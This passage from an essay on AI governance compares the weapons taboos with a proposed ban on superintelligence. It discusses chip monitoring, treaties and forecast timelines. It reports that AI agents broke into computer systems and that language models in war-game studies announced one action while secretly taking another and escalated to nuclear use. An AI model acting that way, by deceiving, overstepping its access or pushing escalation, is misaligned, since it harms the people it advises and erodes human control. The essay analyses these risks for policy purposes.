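| Visibility | Casualties, fallout, chemical traces | Computation inside a data centre |
| Benefit of approaching the line | Mostly military | Largely civilian and commercial |
| Who holds the technology | Mostly states | Mostly companies |
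| Remembered disaster | Ypres, Hiroshima | None on that scale |
| Cost of crossing the line | Still high for a nuclear weapon | Falling as methods improve |
| Effect of one violation | Usually limited | Possibly irreversible |

### Drawing the line

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. His *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. Nobody can measure whether systems fit that description before they exist, and if Miotti is right, it would be too late afterwards. A law would need to limit something inspectors could measure earlier, such as the computing power used in training, and developers would look for ways round it. Germany exploited a similar gap in the Hague declaration, which covered gas projectiles,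 by releasing chlorine from cylinders.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by covering any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. An AI treaty could also define what it covers by purpose, and some developers announce theirs. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes Sam Altman calling OpenAI "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. But a company could easily change its stated purpose and continue the same research.

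Miotti wants a narrow ban rather than a general slowdown, and the history of the ban on poison gas supports him. "No gas" was simple enough for soldiers, voters and enemies to understand, whereas few people would feel revulsion at a company that developed AI slightly too fast.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, a cap on how far any frontier developer's systems surpass people, which could loosen as confidence in safety grows (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. An adjustable cap may be sensible engineering, but it would be hard to turn into a taboo, because a company that exceeded it could claim the cap would soon have been raised anyway.

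### Watching the chips

Many of the authors Hatz reviews think verification would be very difficult, since AI is software that changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. The best reply is to monitor hardware, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers rules on this kind of development relatively tractable to verify. He also points out that nuclear arms control has more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements. AI inspectors would start with almost none of that experience.

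Chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive. A finished model can also be copied, and once its developer or a thief releases it, nobody can take it back.

The amount of hardware needed to train a dangerous model is also likely to fall. A nuclear bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as it did in 1945. But suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. It would take about 3,100 chips after five years and about 100 after ten, which would be easy to hide. If the number halved every two years, reaching 100 would take twenty years. These figures are only illustrative, but chip monitoring would probably work only for a limited time. A ban could extend that time if it also stopped some of the research that reduces the number of chips needed.

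Chip monitoring would do little to control smaller AI systems. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI agents for cyberattacks are cheap and easy to disown. Governments also can't show inspectors the flaws these agents exploit without making the agents useless, because the targets would then fix those flaws. A taboo on such agents would therefore be even harder to establish than one on training frontier models.

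### Valuable technology in private hands

Biologists lost little by renouncing mirror bacteria, but an AI company that stopped short of a dangerous capability might have to give up its next product. Miotti replies that his group's draft bill would not restrict other AI development, including defence work. That would preserve most of the present benefits. But if each more capable model sells better than the last, companies will keep pressing to loosen the limit, and the gain from breaking the rule (B in the first section's inequality) will keep growing.

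Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a government can fine or close a company much more easily than it can punish another government. According to Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and the company had to disable both. If so, the US government can act quickly against a developer. It would be more dangerous if a government took over frontier development, as some people have proposed on the model of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed how little a profession can do when the state orders the violation and keeps it secret.

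### Restraint before a disaster

The response to Hiroshima was less unified than some writers Hatz cites suggest when they contrast it with today's disagreements about AI. Most Americans approved of the bombing at first, and much of the revulsion came only with the fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s. The rule against gas shells is older than gas warfare. So a norm can begin without a massacre, and a peacetime accident can strengthen it if people are ready to see the accident as a reason for the norm.

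AI accidents so far have been poorly suited to creating a taboo. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers in July 2026, but people can't easily picture the victims of a break-in. Persuasion quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency, as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. That may frighten readers, but it may also make generals want the same capability. Hiroshima similarly horrified many people but also led Stalin to speed up his bomb project.

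Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. This is good advice if the next accident could be one we can't recover from, but it means asking people to feel strongly about something that hasn't happened.

### When one violation is enough

The chemical weapons taboo survived violations by Iraq and Syria, but a ban on uncontrollable AI might have to work every time. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of violating the ban in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so in twenty years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If inspections cut each developer's yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance of no violations rises to about 90%. So a level of compliance that would be excellent for most norms could still be too low for a ban on uncontrollable AI.

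The usual safeguard is to set the legal limit well below the level thought dangerous, so that inspectors can catch a violation while it is still harmless. The norm could then survive some failures, as the norm against chemical weapons has. But a lower limit also forbids more of the work that would be useful, which makes the rule harder to accept.

If superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, rivals also have a selfish reason to hold back. The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*, a Hong Kong newspaper editorial, makes this case for an agreement between the United States and China. A small calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10 and puts the cost of an AI that escapes control at 100. It thinks the chance of escape is q. If it expects its rivals to hold back, building pays only when

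10(1 − q) > 100q

This is true when q is below about 9%. Above that, the government should hold back too. But if it is sure a rival will build the same system anyway, it can't avoid the danger by stopping, so it may as well try to win. Shared danger can therefore support a self-enforcing arrangement, but only among governments that take the danger seriously and can check on one another.

Leaders don't yet agree on the danger. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* reports that Altman called a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade unacceptable, and that Trump compared people who worry about AI to those who warn about climate change. A leader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero has no reason to stop, whatever others do.

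Hatz describes a proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that is meant to work without that agreement. Each power would deter the others from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack their AI infrastructure. That might work for a while, but it would be enforcement, and rivals who held back only because they feared sabotage would not have internalized restraint.

### A treaty as a bridge

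A treaty could enforce restraint while officials and engineers got used to it. Some politicians have begun to prepare one. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion an international agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced similar legislation, according to Miotti.

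Later that month, twenty countries and the European Union called for AI to remain under human control, for testing before release, and for governments to consider a new international institution. Even counting each EU member separately, that is at most 47 states, less than a quarter of the UN. The Indian Express notes that the United States, China and India did not sign. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries that matter most.

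Scholars have suggested several designs based on nuclear institutions. One is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Critics reply that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules and that AI changes too fast for such a body to keep up. In other designs, a group of advanced states would restrict access to chips and share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperate. This could divide the world into countries that have powerful AI and countries that must ask for it, a complaint people already make about nuclear weapons.

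Countries are more likely to come to accept an AI treaty if it limits the leading countries and companies as strictly as those trying to catch up. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, largely because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Weimar Germany had a similar grievance, because it disarmed while its neighbours kept their weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals won't consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

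Hatz notes that some authors, including Maas, would rely more on norms, openness and communities of experts where inspection isn't possible. These have helped arms control before, but they can't replace enforcement at the start of an AI treaty, because the norm would have to restrain developers before most of them had accepted it.

### Decades of acceptance, years of AI

Forecasts of when AI could do most human work range from the late 2020s to about 2050, depending partly on what each forecaster counts as such AI. Some insiders expect dangerous systems near the early end of that range. According to Miotti, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

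| Advanced AI arrives | Time from now | What earlier rules had done in a similar time |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | About 2 years | Biologists had working guidelines for recombinant DNA |
| 2035 | About 8 years | The United States had fought in Korea without using nuclear weapons |
| 2050 | About 23 years | The Non-Proliferation Treaty bound West Germany, but German disarmament and the American torture ban had already failed |

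If advanced AI arrives in 2029, generational turnover will contribute almost nothing. Governments would have to rely on enforcement and on whatever caution developers already have. If it arrives in 2035, there would be time for laws, inspectors and professional rules, though probably not for a settled public taboo. If it arrives in 2050, people could grow up with the rule. In the earlier example of turnover, support took 24 years to rise from 30% to 50% of adults, and a rise at that pace would reach half just about in time.

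Even after someone can build a dangerous AI system, the rule has to hold for as long as people want to build one, so enforcement would probably have to last for decades on any of these forecasts. A late date would make the first decades easier, since nobody could break the rule yet. But the mine ban shows that a rule can win wide support while it is easy to follow and still fail when following it requires sacrifice.

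The falling number of chips needed makes this worse. In the faster of the two examples above, monitoring would become very difficult after about ten years, long before most of the public had grown up with the rule. Something else would have to restrain developers until then. The most promising option is acceptance of the rule among the few thousand people who design chips, train frontier models or regulate them. Molecular biologists reached agreement quickly, but there were few of them and most depended on one funder. AI researchers have much more money at stake and no single funder, so they would probably take longer.

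A shock could shorten the process, much as the vandalism of the Cologne synagogue quickly raised West German support for punishing antisemitism. But the effect of a shock fades. In Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which powerful people took radical plans for nuclear control seriously, and it ended without an agreement. A treaty draft and trained inspectors would be most useful if they were ready before the shock came.

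A pause could also provide time, but how much depends on who joins. A company that pauses alone can wait only until its rivals catch up. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, also in Hatz's review, suggests that this wouldn't take long, because ideas leaked to the Soviet Union even from Los Alamos. A joint pause of two years could be enough to write rules and set up inspections, much as the biologists used theirs, but it would hardly change what the public believes. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, the first models trained afterwards might also be a larger and riskier step. A pause of twenty years would allow time for real acceptance, but governments would have to enforce it for most of that time.

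### Do the taboos carry over to machines?

Human officials have sometimes refused to discuss nuclear weapons. AI systems that advise officials may not share this reluctance. The American military used Anthropic's Claude during its January 2026 raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists.

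In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and no model ever chose to give in. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. (King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the 95% figure to signalling, which is a weaker act than using the weapons.)

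The models did treat all-out war as different from lesser escalation. It happened three times, and a model chose it only once. The other two times, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and the game's random accidents raised it to all-out war. GPT-5.2 also tried to restrict its strikes to military targets. But it was restrained mainly in games without a deadline, and it won none of those. In games with a deadline, it became far more willing to use nuclear weapons and won 75% of the time. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training created a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition.

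The rules of the game probably account for some of this. Territory moved towards whichever side escalated further in a turn, and a large enough gain won the game, so the rules rewarded escalation. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, an unsigned critique, adds that the paper had no peer review, a small sample and no human players for comparison. These objections are fair, and without human players the study can't establish that people would have behaved better under the same rules.

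Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models provide evidence about the models and not about human crises. This limits the games' use for predicting wars, but not their relevance here, since the concern is the models' own behaviour. One reason they suggest for that behaviour is that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use the bomb to make their threats credible, while officials express many of their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from them.

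A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models many versions of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. But the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. This study had no human comparison either.

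The two results conflict less than they seem. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of separate decisions would have about a 47% chance of choosing it at least once in 31. Repetition therefore explains part of the gap, and the rewards for escalation may explain much of the rest.

Neither study found restraint stable enough to call a taboo. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less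 often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, whereas a person who thought nuclear use unthinkable would reject it in either language.

Developers could train a model to be more cautious, and every copy would have the same training, but they could also remove that caution in the next version without the years of argument it would take to change an army's habits. For now, human leaders would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they would still fear condemnation and retaliation. The more immediate risk is that AI advisers could weaken leaders' habit of leaving nuclear weapons out of the discussion. During planning for the Gulf War, Colin Powell said, "Let's not even think about nukes", but an AI adviser that includes a nuclear threat in up to a fifth of its answers would keep putting the idea in front of people who might never have raised it.
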